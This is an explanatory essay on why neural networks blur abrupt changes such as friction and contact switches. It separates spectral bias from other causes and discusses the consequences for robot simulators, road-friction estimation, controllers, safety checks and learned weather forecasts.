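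In *Neural Robot Dynamics*, Xu, Heiden and colleagues (2025) replaced the part of a robot simulator that computes motion and contact forces with a network called NeRD. A conventional algorithm still detected collisions, and NeRD could handle contacts only at points chosen in advance. *FlashNeRD* (2026) removes this restriction, among other changes. A robot that used the new model to plan its movements climbed all six test platforms, but only one when it used the version with fixed contact points. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar benefit for objects that a robot manipulates. Predictions from models that ignored contact drifted from the true motion, while a model that first inferred where contact occurred could follow an object as it slipped.

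In *PaletteSim*, which describes the newest of these simulators, Son, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite the 2021 study as evidence that abrupt velocity changes are hard to learn. Their simulator first calculates how everything would move without contact. A graph network then finds the contacts itself and corrects the positions of selected surface points. They trained the network on simulations from four physics engines, with an adjustable input that blends the engines' different contact responses. After they fitted this input and the physical settings to 400 real tosses of the acrylic cube, the simulator predicted 85 other tosses more accurately than two conventional engines and two learned simulators, including NeRD.

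Son and colleagues also removed parts of their model to see which ones mattered. The table gives the average position error over the first 1.2 seconds for robots on rough ground and for simple objects thrown together.

| Model | Robots | Thrown objects |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 15 cm | 31 cm |
| Without the calculated free motion | 34 cm | 70 cm |
| Without built-in rotational symmetry | 66 cm | 37 cm |
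| With a transformer over the whole scene instead of the graph network | 60 cm | 71 cm |

Much of these models' error may come from what they have to learn besides the jump. The error more than doubled when the network had to learn free motion, which is smooth, so spectral bias does not readily explain the increase. The robot model did far worse without built-in symmetry, although rotating a scene does not make its impacts any sharper. An error of 31 centimetres is large for thrown objects, but even a model with a perfectly sharp contact law could end up far from the true positions, because small mistakes before a collision can send objects in quite different directions.

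## When is something other than spectral bias to blame?

Spectral bias is only one reason a network might blur a jump. A network will also blur a jump if its input lacks the variable that determines which rule applies, if its inputs are noisy, if it has few examples near the switch, or if its designers have constrained it to be smooth. Longer training fixes none of these problems, so the cause is worth finding before choosing a remedy.

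### Averaging over dry road and ice

Suppose a network has to predict the friction between a car's tyres and the road. The coefficient is 0.9 on dry road and 0.2 on ice, 5% of the data come from ice, and nothing in the input reveals which surface the car is on. If the network predicts c, its mean squared error is

0.95 (0.9 − c)² + 0.05 (0.2 − c)²

This is lowest when c is the average, 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865. With that much friction, a car braking from 20 metres per second stops in about 24 metres. On ice it needs about 102 metres, and after the first 24 it is still travelling at 17.5 metres per second.

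Spectral bias does not cause this error. The best prediction is a constant, which has the lowest possible frequency, so a network without spectral bias would make the same error. Training on absolute error instead of squared error would not help, because the best prediction would then be the median, 0.9, as if there were no ice.

The same averaging can turn a jump into a slope. Suppose the network also receives the car's position, on a road where the ice begins in a slightly different place each day. On any one day the friction drops abruptly, but the friction at each position, averaged over many days, falls gradually along the road, and the network learns this gradual fall. *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which the unknown quantity is close to either a or −a with equal probability. The best prediction under squared error is 0, a value that almost never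 occurs.

Adding a suspected hidden variable to the input tests whether its absence is to blame. *Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering* (Huang, 2026) did this with artificial data in which every input had five correct outputs, each from a different random function. The error was the squared distance to the nearest correct output. Without a label to identify the function, the error stayed between 1.30 and 1.41 as the data grew from 400 to 2,500 examples, and a larger network did no better. With the label, the error fell from about 0.21 to 0.09. Random labels helped little, so the improvement came from the information in the label and not just from the extra input.

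This score shows that a network can learn each outcome separately, but not that it can predict which one will occur. On the road, a model that always predicted 0.9 would get a perfect score, because 0.9 is one of the two possible values.

The test can also understate the problem if the added variable is a rough estimate. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the network's bias shrank as the data grew when it received the missing variable exactly, but that part of the bias remained regardless of the amount of data when the variable was noisy.

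When the hidden variable was never recorded, ordinary statistics may not show what kind of mechanism is missing. Jiang, Andreou and Chen (2026), in *Causal Fingerprints Reveal Hidden Mechanisms in Partially-Observed Dynamical Systems*, compared models that had closely matched statistics but different hidden mechanisms. In one pair, the observed system switched between two stable states by itself in one model and followed a hidden switching force in the other. Using the same recorded trajectory for both models, they calculated how much each model's estimate of the hidden state changed when later observations were included, and found different patterns. The method can only compare mechanisms that someone has already proposed.

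### Estimating road friction

For a car, the hidden variable is friction, which the system should ideally estimate before the driver brakes hard. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026), in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, note that current emergency braking systems assume a dry road when calculating the time to a collision, to avoid false alarms. They tried to detect snow and ice during ordinary cruising, when the tyres barely slip and so provide little information for conventional methods.

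The data came from an electric car with winter tyres, driven for about 20 hours on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice. An optical sensor supplied the correct labels. An ensemble of decision trees used four quantities calculated from 4 seconds of wheel speeds and acceleration. It recognised 98% of the grippy cases and 92% of the slippery ones. A neural network that received 2 seconds of raw signals recognised 99% and 89%.

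These figures are probably optimistic. The 4-second windows of data started only 0.1 seconds apart, and Hariharan and colleagues split them at random into training and test sets. A test window could therefore share 3.9 seconds with a training window, a problem they acknowledge. The models gave few false alarms on dry roads during longer drives they had not trained on, but the researchers did not measure error rates on those drives.

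Even if the figures hold up, the warning would give only partial information about friction. In the braking example, where 5% of the data come from ice, about 71% of the tree model's warnings would be correct. A friction model trained on squared error with only this warning as input would predict about 0.40 whenever the warning was on. That implies a stopping distance of about 50 metres, which is much better than 24 metres but still half the distance needed on ice.

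The system is also poorly suited to detecting the moment of change. It smooths its last 30 outputs to keep the warning stable, which delays the warning by about 3 seconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time. Hariharan and colleagues excluded wet roads and transitions between surfaces from their data, and they suggest sudden changes of friction for future tests.

Another approach is to give the network a short history so it can infer the friction. The vehicle model in *Smooth Model Predictive Path Integral Control without Smoothing* (2021) received recent states and driving commands, and predicted motion accurately on the same track at friction values absent from its training data. *Physics Embedded Neural Network Vehicle Model and Applications in Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2022) uses a similar history because the same steering can produce completely different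 motion on different surfaces. For braking, *A Data-Driven Slip Estimation Approach for Effective Braking Control* (2022) proposes a network that takes successive pairs of slip and friction values and estimates the slip at which the tyre grips best.

History helps only if it contains evidence of friction. The 2021 study included drives with rapidly changing random commands, which probably revealed much more about the surface than gentle driving would. The network also has to use the evidence, which the models in Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor experiment largely failed to do. Other sensors might help during gentle driving. *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) describes methods that measure tyre tread deformation or classify the road by tyre noise.

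Estimating friction after the drive is easier, because later measurements can correct earlier estimates. Ojala simulated a car that accelerated, braked and steered sharply across patches of different friction, and compared his offline method with eight online filters. The four basic filters had mean absolute errors of 0.26 to 0.29 in the friction coefficient. The four adaptive filters, which ignored measurements when the slip was too small to distinguish from noise, had errors of 0.10 to 0.14. The offline method had an error of 0.05. Ojala expects it to do worse with natural driving, which reaches the limit of grip less often.

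An offline estimate comes too late to help the car that recorded the data, but connected cars could share such estimates as a map. A following car would then know about the ice before reaching it, which isn't possible with any of the online methods above.

### Noisy inputs

Noise can blur a jump even when the input includes the right variable. Suppose the target is sign(x), but the network receives a reading y, which is x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If all values of x were equally likely beforehand, then x, given the reading, follows a normal distribution centred on y. The chance that x is positive is Φ(y/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best prediction under squared error is therefore

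Φ(y/σ) − [1 − Φ(y/σ)] = 2Φ(y/σ) − 1

This is a smooth ramp that passes through 0 at y = 0 and reaches 0.68 at y = σ and 0.95 at y = 2σ. A straight line with the ramp's central gradient would reach 1 at 1.25σ, so noise of 0.08 in the block's velocity is enough to produce a slope with a half-width of 0.1.

More training cannot improve on this ramp, because it is already the best prediction from a noisy reading. It becomes a mistake when the model treats its input as exact, as it does in a rollout. The model then applies weakened friction at low speeds, and a block that should stick creeps instead. (Noise also makes the switch itself harder to find, and Murari and colleagues derive how large a jump must be to stand out.)

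Measurement error can blur an abrupt change even when no neural network is involved. Medicaid, a public health insurance programme in the United States, is open only to families with incomes below a strict cutoff. Yet in *The Devil is in the Tails* (Pei and Shen, 2016), the share of people with Medicaid coverage changes smoothly with income, because the incomes come from a survey and contain errors. Pei and Shen point out that continuous measurement error removes the jump completely, even if the error is very small.

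*When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?* (Dong and Kolesár, 2021) shows that a jump has a useful interpretation despite measurement error if every reading falls on the correct side of the threshold and the reading otherwise affects the outcome smoothly. Dropping cases close to the threshold can sometimes ensure that the remaining readings are on the correct side, but it loses the data nearest the switch. If the error in the block's velocity never exceeded 0.01, for example, every reading further than 0.01 from zero would have the right sign.

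Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, tested the effect of noise on a neural network with an especially simple target, the straight line y = 2x. When the noise in the input was as large as the spread of the true values, the slope of the predictions against the true values fell to about 0.5. When it was a third as large, the slope was about 0.9. A straight line has no sharp detail, so spectral bias is not a plausible explanation. The flattening also matched the formula for ordinary linear regression:

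slope = 1 / [1 + (σ/s)²]

where s is the standard deviation of the true inputs. The number of examples does not appear in the formula, and changing the amount of weight decay had no effect in the experiment. Ting notes that people sometimes blame this flattening on too few extreme examples.

Ting corrects for input noise of known size by estimating the true inputs along with the network's parameters. A simpler test is to average repeated readings. Averaging four independent readings halves the noise, so it should also halve the width of the ramp. Without repeated readings, one can add known amounts of noise, observe how the result changes and extrapolate back to zero noise. Pei and Shen adapt a method of this kind, which requires knowing the size of the original noise.

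### Few examples near the switch

The gap between the nearest training examples on either side of the switch also limits how accurately a network can locate the switch. If n examples lie at random velocities between −2 and 2, the gap around zero averages about 8/n. A straight slope across that gap has a half-width of 4/n, which is 0.08 for 50 examples but only 0.004 for 1,000. A much wider slope is therefore unlikely to be caused by too few examples, at least if velocity is the only input. With more inputs, the examples have to cover the whole switching surface, unless the network learns that the other inputs do not affect where the switch is.

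Collecting more examples in the switching band may not show whether spectral bias or a shortage of data is to blame, because the extra examples would sharpen the jump in either case. Basri and colleagues showed that networks learn high frequencies faster where data is denser.

Checking how well the network fits the training examples closest to the switch helps determine whether it has too little data. If it fits them well and errs only in the gap between them, it needs more examples. If it misses those training examples, a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the error.

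### Smoothness by design

Some training methods limit a network's Lipschitz constant, which caps how fast its output can change with its input. Spectral normalisation, for example, restricts how much each layer can stretch its input. Despite its name, it is unrelated to spectral bias. The block's friction jumps by 1, so under a Lipschitz limit of 5 the learned transition must have a half-width of at least 0.1.

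Weight decay is less strict, because it trades steepness against error. For velocities spread evenly between −2 and 2, a straight slope of half-width w adds w/24 to the mean squared error. A network with one hidden layer can build the slope from two ReLUs, but the squares of their weights must add up to at least 2/w, leaving out bias terms. If the penalty is α times that sum, the total to minimise is

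w/24 + 2α/w

which is lowest at w = √(48α). For α = 0.0001, that gives a half-width of about 0.07. Training for longer would bring the network closer to this slope but would not make it any steeper. A deeper network can build the same slope with smaller weights, so weight decay may blur it less.

Training data can also make a network smoother. Mixup, a common technique for image networks, trains them on blends of two images. In experiments by Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, a little Mixup increased both the networks' accuracy and their steepness between classes relative to within them. Strong Mixup reduced both.

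If a constraint is blurring the jump, relaxing it should make the jump sharper. Ojala compared smoother and rougher fits for the offline friction method, which draws a smooth curve through scattered friction estimates and does not track changes of surface perfectly. Allowing a rougher curve barely changed the mean absolute error, from 0.050 to 0.051. Using the nearest estimate instead of a curve, which allows sudden jumps, raised the error to 0.072. Ojala attributes the imperfect transitions to a lack of data there. These results are consistent with that, but they are averages over the whole route and could hide an improvement close to the transitions.

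### Telling the causes apart

For most of these causes, we can estimate how wide the slope should be. The table gives the half-width each would produce at the block's friction jump, assuming n velocities spread from −2 to 2 and no other cause present.

| Cause | Test | Expected half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden variable | Add it to the input | Depends on how much the hidden switching point varies |
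| Noise of size σ in the velocity | Reduce the noise | 1.25σ |
| Few examples | Sample the band more densely | About 4/n |
| Lipschitz limit ℓ | Raise the limit | At least 1/(2ℓ) |
| Weight decay α | Lower α | About √(48α) |
| Spectral bias | Train longer on the same data | Shrinks as 1/√t, where t is training time |

If a slope has a half-width of 0.1 and the velocity noise is only 0.001, for instance, noise is not the main cause.

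Only spectral bias predicts that, with longer training on fixed data, the network will keep sharpening the jump by fitting low frequencies first and higher ones later. With the other causes, the jump settles at a fixed width once the network has learned the best prediction available to it. To tell them apart, one can save the network at intervals during training and take a Fourier transform of its output along a line that crosses the jump, with the other inputs held constant.

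The result can be less clear in practice. A network that trains for long enough may start to memorise noise in its examples, which adds high frequencies to its output and raises its error on new data without improving its fit to the jump. If all frequencies improve together, as in the dense networks of Ainslie and colleagues, training is slow for a reason other than spectral bias. Many training schedules also shrink the training steps almost to zero by the end, and further training with such small steps would change little whatever the cause.

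A useful control is to keep the recorded inputs but replace the outputs with an artificial jump calculated from them. Hidden variables and measurement noise cannot affect this task, because the network's inputs fully determine the outputs. If the network learns the artificial jump sharply, hidden variables or measurement noise probably caused the original blur. If it still produces a slope, the likely causes are too few examples, imposed smoothness or spectral bias.

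Parmar and colleagues came fairly close to a full diagnosis in their experiment with the hard die, because they had already checked the effects of noise, weight decay and the amount of data. But they stopped training once the validation error had not improved for 30 passes through the data, so their results don't show whether the networks would have learned a sharper contact with more training, which would point to spectral bias.

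## Does a blurred switch harm a controller or help it?

A blurred switch can harm or help a controller, depending on how the controller uses the model. It harms a controller that relies on the model to predict where a machine will come to rest, or whether it will move at all. It can help when the controller uses the model only to choose its next action, because many planning methods require an estimate of how a slightly different action would change the outcome, and a jump provides little information about that.

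### Creep in place of sticking

Suppose the block on its rough surface is at rest 0.3 from the spring's neutral position, with no periodic push. The spring pulls with a force of 0.3, but friction can resist up to 0.5, so the block stays where it is.

Now replace sign(p) in the friction law with a ramp that equals p/w for speeds below w and ±1 beyond. At zero velocity the ramp gives no friction, so the block starts to move. It soon reaches a speed at which friction and drag balance the spring:

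(μ/w + c) p = −q

For w = 0.1 the factor in brackets is 5.1. The block creeps at a speed of about 0.06 and covers 63% of the distance to the neutral position in about 5 time units, a little less than one period of the frictionless oscillator. For w = 0.01 this takes about 50 time units. In both cases the modelled block ends up at q = 0, its only resting place, whereas the real block can rest anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. A sharper ramp therefore delays the error without reducing its final size.

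Rachinskii, Ruderman and Zagvozdkin (2026), in *Dynamics of a 3D leader-follower system coupled via friction interface*, analyse a system in which one mass drags another through a frictional contact, a spring holds the second mass back, and a controller pushes the first mass in proportion to the second one's position. When the controller's gain equals the spring's stiffness, the system has a line segment of rest states, in which static friction balances the other forces. Under certain conditions, a slightly higher gain produces small cycles of sticking and slipping that start from the ends of this segment. If a ramp replaced the sign function in the friction law, friction would vanish whenever the masses moved together, and the segment would shrink to a single point.

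This matters for precise positioning. If a controller pushes in proportion to the position error with a gain of 10, the real block can stop up to 0.5/10 = 0.05 from the target, whereas the blurred model predicts that it will always get there eventually. An engineer who tuned the controller on the model would see no need for integral action, which pushes harder the longer an error lasts. When friction is greater at rest than in motion, however, integral action can build up force until the block breaks loose, overshoots and sticks on the other side, again and again. A model with a plain ramp doesn't reproduce this cycle either.

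A blurred switch also makes friction compensation too weak at low speeds. This compensation adds a force to cancel the friction expected at the desired speed. At a speed of 0.02, the ramp with w = 0.1 gives a friction force of 0.1 instead of 0.5, so the added force is 0.4 too small and the block doesn't move until feedback supplies the rest. Above a speed of 0.1 the compensation is correct, so the fault might go unnoticed until the machine has to move slowly or reverse.

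However, compensating with the true law can also work badly. If the controller applied 0.5 times the sign of the measured velocity, sensor noise would make the force flip between +0.5 and −0.5 while the machine stood still. A ramp avoids this, so it can be a sensible rule for choosing the force even when it predicts the block's motion badly.

### What happens inside the switch

A ramp is only one way to fill in a jump, and the choice can affect more than the speed of creep. Jeffrey (2018), in *The ghosts of departed quantities in switches and transitions*, writes the law near a switch as

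f = ½(1 + λ) f⁺ + ½(1 − λ) f⁻ + (λ² − 1) g

where f⁺ and f⁻ are the laws on the two sides, and λ goes from −1 to +1 across the switch. The first two terms are Filippov's blend. The last term is hidden outside the switch, where λ² = 1 makes it vanish, but inside the switch it can change the motion completely.

In one of Jeffrey's examples, the state sticks at the switching surface, even though its speed is 1 on both sides and it would be expected to pass straight through. The speed is given by 2λ² − 1, which falls to zero inside the switch at λ = −1/√2. In another example, a hidden term in λ³ makes the state oscillate forever, whereas Filippov's blend predicts that it settles at a point on the surface. Jeffrey had earlier constructed a switch with chaotic motion inside it.

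The paper with the chaotic switch also describes a control circuit that disconnects part of itself when a voltage exceeds a threshold. With Filippov's blend, the voltage stays at the threshold while the current grows without limit. With a modest hidden term, the circuit settles safely from the same starting state. Jeffrey chose the term for demonstration and did not derive it from the physics of a particular device, so the example shows only that what happens inside a switch can determine whether a circuit is stable.

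For learned models, the most informative example may be an oscillator whose driving force changes frequency when its velocity changes sign. Jeffrey found that smoothing the switch by blending the two forces gave a simple repeating motion, while blending the two frequencies gave a complicated and perhaps chaotic one. A modeller could choose between these by accident, because a network that outputs the acceleration blends forces when it blurs the switch, while a network that outputs the frequency, for use in a known formula, blends frequencies.

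Jeffrey found that large enough noise or a coarse simulation can erase hidden terms. In the oscillating example, the oscillation disappeared when the simulation's time step was at least four times the width parameter of the smoothed switch. Noisy machines may therefore follow Filippov's blend more closely than quiet ones.

The friction law of the block is less sensitive, because any steadily rising slope leads to creep. But a slope that overshoots acts like extra static friction. With the 2.8% overshoot that gradual learning produces under the k² rule, the model's friction peaks at about 0.528. A steady push of 0.51 would make the real block slip and accelerate, but the model's block would only creep, because the push is below the peak. Jeffrey notes that hidden terms can represent real static friction, so an overshoot could be right by luck.

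### Blurred value functions

Some controllers learn from rewards instead of planning with a model of motion. These reinforcement learning systems often use a value function, which estimates the total future reward from a given state and action. If a neural network represents the value function, spectral bias can blur it.

*Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation* (Yang, Ajay and Agrawal, 2022) demonstrated this on a toy problem. The state is a number between 0 and 1, which is also the reward. For each of two actions, a zigzag line with ten randomly placed kinks gives the next state as a function of the current one. These rules are simple, but over many steps each zigzag is applied to the output of the last, so the value function contains more high frequencies as the horizon gets longer.

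A four-layer network fitted this function badly after 400 passes through the data. It did no better when Yang and colleagues trained it directly on the correct values, so the reinforcement learning procedure did not cause the poor fit. A 12-layer network also failed. The four-layer network did fit the function well after 2,000 passes, as expected if it was learning the high frequencies slowly.

To fix this, they replaced the first layer with sine waves of adjustable frequency, known as Fourier features. The modified network fitted the toy problem in 400 passes. On simulated robots from the DeepMind control suite, a standard set of tasks, it matched an ordinary network on the simpler tasks and did better on the complex ones. It needed only a quarter as many training updates to match the ordinary network's performance on one walking task, and a sixth as many on a four-legged running task, which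 cut the computer's running time by 32%.

The modified network was also more stable. Reinforcement learning normally uses a delayed copy of the value network, called a target network, because otherwise each update shifts the values that the network is trained to match. Without the copy, the ordinary network failed on all eight tasks, while the modified one lost only a little performance on seven of them.

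This stability makes the robot results harder to interpret. Fourier features help a network learn high frequencies, but they also reduce how much an update in one state changes the values of others, and either effect could explain the gains. Alexander Li and Deepak Pathak, who independently developed a similar method in 2021, emphasised that it can smooth out noise. Yang and colleagues disagree and think ordinary value networks mainly underfit real detail. The toy problem supports them, and the modified network's value estimates were also more accurate on the robots, but they did not run the same diagnosis there.

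### Why a planner may need a smooth model

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model of motion to plan a short sequence of actions, applies the first, and then plans again from the new state. A gradient-based planner simulates a candidate sequence, calculates how a small change in each action would affect the final cost, and adjusts the actions to reduce that cost.

Suppose the planner has to move the stuck block to a new position, starting from a push of 0.2. Under the true law, the block stays still at a push of 0.2 and at 0.21, so the derivative is zero and the planner can't tell from it that a push above 0.5 would work. In the model with w = 0.1, the block creeps, and each extra 0.1 of push adds about 0.02 to its speed. This creep is a wrong prediction for a block at rest, but it gives the planner a slope to follow until the push is strong enough to move the real block.

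A steep ramp causes a different problem by making the simulation's derivatives too large to be of much use to a planner. With time steps of 0.02, a simple simulation multiplies a small velocity error inside the ramp by about 1 − 0.02μ/w at each step. This factor is 0.9 for w = 0.1 and −9 for w = 0.001. After ten steps at rest, the derivative of the final velocity with respect to the initial velocity is about 0.35 for the wide ramp and 3.5 billion for the narrow one.

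### A smooth model for a walking robot

In *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates*, Moore, Lee and Chen (2026) deliberately smoothed the learned model of a four-legged robot. They argue that ordinary networks cause difficulties for planners by reproducing the steep changes that occur when a foot lands and by adding bumps of their own where data are sparse.

They limit both by setting a budget for the network's Lipschitz constant. Each layer has its own limit on how much it can stretch differences between inputs, and the product of these limits bounds the whole network. If two layers have limits of 3 and 4, together they can stretch differences by at most 12. Training adds a penalty when the product exceeds the budget. The bound is loose, so a network with a budget of 10,000, which they used in most comparisons, may not actually be that steep anywhere.

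In an earlier method, the training penalty shrinks the smallest of the layers' limits fastest, so one layer can end up passing on almost no information. Moore and colleagues changed the formula so that the penalty shrinks every limit by the same proportion.

They also changed the loss, because most of the model's errors were small but some were far larger than expected under a normal distribution. The heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution fitted the errors better. In one dimension, the corresponding loss is log(1 + e²/σ²), where e is the error and σ its typical size. Under squared error, an error of 10σ contributes a gradient ten times as large as an error of σ does. Under the Cauchy loss, its gradient is only a fifth as large, so a few violent impacts can't dominate training.

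The table compares an ordinary network with a smooth one in simulation. Both used the Cauchy loss and a gradient-based planner with access to the robot's exact state. A trial succeeded if the robot's body and hips stayed off the ground for 11 seconds.

| Task | Ordinary network: cost | Successes | Smooth network: cost | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trotting in place | 2.54 | 5/5 | 1.87 | 5/5 |
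| Trotting forwards | 3.86 | 5/5 | 3.46 | 5/5 |
| Trotting sideways | 256 | 0/5 | 3.99 | 5/5 |
| Galloping | 53.3 | 0/5 | 15.4 | 5/5 |

Where ordinary networks already performed adequately, the smooth network typically lowered the control cost by 10–50%. Yet its average one-step prediction error was higher, at 0.571 against 0.476. The contrast was even sharper in a test of larger networks. A network that stayed far above its smoothness budget for most of training had a lower rollout error than the smooth network (about 0.75 against 0.87) but a much higher control cost (89.5 against 11.8).

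Smoothing also helped a planner that doesn't use derivatives, so better derivatives can't be the only reason smoothing helps. This planner tries many random variations of its plan and favours those that the model predicts will work well. It failed all five sideways trials with the ordinary network and succeeded in all five with the smooth one. The ordinary network's spurious bumps may have made bad plans look good.

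The Cauchy loss mattered most when the robot had to estimate its own state from noisy sensors. With squared error, the smooth system's cost for sideways trotting rose from 4.67 with exact states to 22.5 with estimated ones. With the Cauchy loss it rose only from 3.99 to 4.10.

If spectral bias makes networks learn low frequencies first, stopping training early should leave a smoother model. Moore and colleagues stopped an ordinary network after 12,500 of its 100,000 training steps and found that its derivatives were smoother. With the gradient-based planner, the early-stopped network succeeded at trotting left in all five trials, which the fully trained network never did. But it succeeded at trotting right in only three of five trials with exact states and none with estimated states, and it failed every gallop with exact states. Spectral bias may therefore provide some useful smoothing on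 its own, but not reliably. More smoothing isn't always better, since networks with very tight budgets learned slowly.

The same frozen model then controlled a real robot, which walked on slopes, slippery ground and deep debris. These demonstrations did not compare the model with ordinary networks. The hardware tests also revealed a fault in the planner's goals. The robot fell when it tried to stop from high speed, and Moore and colleagues had to change the weights in the cost function.

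Yang and colleagues gained from sharper networks on the toy problem, where their value network had missed much of the function's real structure. Moore and colleagues gained from smoother networks, but their model of the robot's motion had already captured the main structure and was adding harmful detail.

### How many contact modes does a task need?

A controller may also be able to ignore most regime changes. *Task-Driven Hybrid Model Reduction for Dexterous Manipulation* (Jin and Posa, 2022) studies systems with thousands of contact modes, which are combinations of contacts such as one finger sliding on an object while two others stick to it. Its models use a separate linear law for each mode and limit the number of modes. Training alternates between fitting the model and using it to control the full system, so the model learns mainly from situations the controller creates.

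In one set of artificial systems with 20 state variables, random actions produced about 2,860 modes. A controller whose model used only about 7 modes of its own scored just 1% worse on the control objective than a controller with the full model. Under the simpler controller, the full system visited only about 50 modes, so good control kept it away from most of them.

Even a model with two modes lost only 1.1% on systems of the same size. Their coefficients were random, and the task may have been too easy to show how many modes a real task needs.

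The test with a simulated three-fingered hand is more realistic. The hand had to turn and move a cube on a table, a task estimated to have several thousand modes. Jin and Posa allowed 32 modes, and the learned controllers used about 15. After less than five minutes of training, they turned the cube to within about 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of the target on average. The controller that also moved the cube sometimes failed. In one case the cube reached the target, but a finger kept sliding along its side and turned it away. Jin and Posa suspect that training included too few targets in the regions where failures were common.

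Jin and Posa's models leave out some modes rather than blurring the boundaries between them, and one learned mode often covers several kinds of contact. The models are also continuous, so they can't represent the jump in velocity at an impact, although Jin and Posa expect impacts to matter little in many manipulation tasks. A robot that has to catch or strike an object might need a model that can represent that jump.

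### Planning and verification

Engineers can avoid much of the conflict by using one model to plan actions and another to check that those actions are safe. The planning model needs to steer the search towards good actions, but it can be wrong about details because the controller measures the new state and plans again, 50 times a second for the quadruped. The verification model has to cover what the real system might do, including in rare states near a switch.

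In both robotics papers, the model used for planning is separate from the system used for testing. Moore and colleagues planned with a smooth network but scored the robot's behaviour in the MuJoCo simulator. They kept MuJoCo's default contacts because those are stiff, and they state that the smoothing is meant to help the planner, not to improve physical accuracy. Jin and Posa likewise ran their reduced controller on the full system. If the two teams had judged success by their planning models' predictions, the results would provide little evidence about safety.

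Jin and Posa's figures also show why a planning model is poorly suited to verifying safety. In the case with about 7 modes, the prediction error was 1.9% on states and actions produced by the controller but 16.6% on random ones. A safety check has to cover what happens after an unexpected shove, which may put the system where the model is least accurate.

Replanning can correct a mistake only if the controller still has enough time and grip after the switch, and a car that reaches ice too fast has neither. The separation is also incomplete when a planner enforces safety limits itself. Moore and colleagues' planner can include constraints, but it evaluates them with the smooth model, so a plan that satisfies them in the model may still violate them in reality. A separate check of the chosen action would be wise for safety-critical limits.

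A few successful trials do not verify a controller either, because one that fails 45% of the time still has about a 5% chance of succeeding in five trials in a row.

### How a safety margin fails at the switch

Suppose a spring has to close a safety valve when the power fails. In the block's units, the spring pushes with a force of 0.3, but friction can resist up to 0.5, so the real valve sticks open.

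An engineer checks the valve with the ramp model of half-width 0.1, which predicts that the valve will creep shut at a speed of 0.06. As a safety margin, the engineer subtracts three times the model's RMS error from the spring's force. The RMS error over velocities from −2 to 2 is 0.065, so this leaves a force of 0.105. The modelled valve still closes, at a speed of 0.021, so it passes the check.

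The margin fails because the model's error reaches 0.5 just where the valve sticks. A sharper model, with a half-width of 0.01, reduces the RMS error to 0.020 and the margin to 0.06, but it still wrongly predicts that the valve will close, and the engineer is now more confident in that prediction.

A proof about the network can be wrong about the real system in the same way. Verification software can test a network at selected points and use its Lipschitz constant to bound its output between them. The wide ramp has a slope of 5, so its friction force can change by at most 0.1 between velocities 0.02 apart. A proof based on that bound would be correct for the network, but the real force can change by 1 over the same interval.

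A safer check would allow friction to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5 whenever the velocity lies in the switching band, and require the valve to close in every case. This valve would correctly fail unless its spring were stronger than 0.5. The limits have to come from measuring the force needed to move a stationary valve, because data from a moving valve don't show any extra static friction.

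This check is too cautious for the opposite question of whether a parked load will stay put. It allows friction to be zero, so it can never confirm that the load is safe on a slope. Confirming that requires a model with the actual rule for sticking, in which friction exactly matches the push, up to its limit.

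## Does spectral bias spoil forecasts of extreme weather and climate shifts?

A weather forecast has to run without new measurements, unlike a controller that keeps replanning. Learned weather models typically advance 6 to 24 hours at a time, so a ten-day forecast is a rollout of 10 to 40 steps. Spectral bias may contribute to the failure of very long rollouts. It explains less convincingly why forecasts underestimate hurricane strength and miss temperature records, where the training loss and the training data seem to matter more.

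### How small errors reach the large scales

In weather and climate forecasting, "spectral bias" usually means that a predicted map lacks fine detail. These frequencies describe variation across the map, as they did along the stretched string, not variation over the network's input. A map without fine detail therefore doesn't prove that the network learned low frequencies first.

Fine detail matters in a fluid because waves of different sizes interact. A moving fluid carries its own velocity along, so its equations multiply velocities together, and multiplying two waves creates new ones:

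2 sin(50x) sin(51x) = cos(x) − cos(101x)

Two fine waves of nearly equal frequency, such as 50 and 51, produce one very broad wave and one even finer wave. A model that leaves out these two waves also loses their effect on the broad wave, so its next step starts from a slightly wrong large-scale flow.

Chaos then amplifies the error. If the error doubles every two days, it grows from 0.1% to 100% in about 20 days. This would happen even to a perfect model that started from imperfect measurements. But a good physics-based model still produces realistic weather after its forecast no longer matches the actual weather, and a learned model may not.

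Chattopadhyay, Sun and Hassanzadeh (2023), in *Challenges of learning multi-scale dynamics with AI weather models*, ran several leading models far beyond their usual forecast range. GraphCast from Google DeepMind, FourCastNet from Nvidia, and a version of Huawei's Pangu-Weather with one-hour steps all became unstable. Pangu-Weather with longer steps and a second version of FourCastNet produced plausible-looking maps, but their ten-year averages were wrong. Pangu-Weather, for instance, produced strong average high-altitude winds near the equator, where the average should be close to zero. The small scales were already wrong after the first step, but the usual accuracy scores did not reveal this because they depend mainly on the large scales.

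Chattopadhyay and colleagues call spectral bias the universal cause of these failures, but their own experiments are less clear-cut. They trained a small convolutional network on a simplified two-layer atmosphere and tried three remedies. The first penalized errors in the fine waves. The second used a Runge–Kutta integrator, which evaluates the network four times per step to reduce time-stepping error. The third adjusted the network's last layers every two days during the rollout to keep the fine waves at their average strength in the training data.

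| Network | Long rollouts |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Unrealistic when checked at 100 days |
| With the fine-wave penalty | Error grew faster than in the ordinary network |
| With Runge–Kutta steps | Error grew more slowly for about 30 days, but was very large by 60 |
| With both | Error stayed stable for about 30 days, but was very large by 60 |
| With both and the correction | Realistic statistics over 300,000 days |

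The fine-wave penalty is the most direct test. With it, the network gave even the finest waves the right strength after one step, but its rollouts got worse. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that turbulence amplifies even the smallest remaining errors. That may be right, but turbulence would also amplify small-scale errors that had any other cause. The correction that finally worked pushes the fine waves back to their usual strength whatever made them drift, so its success doesn't show what caused the drift either. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also acknowledge that GraphCast's small-scale error seemed to stay constant, and that its instability may have another cause.

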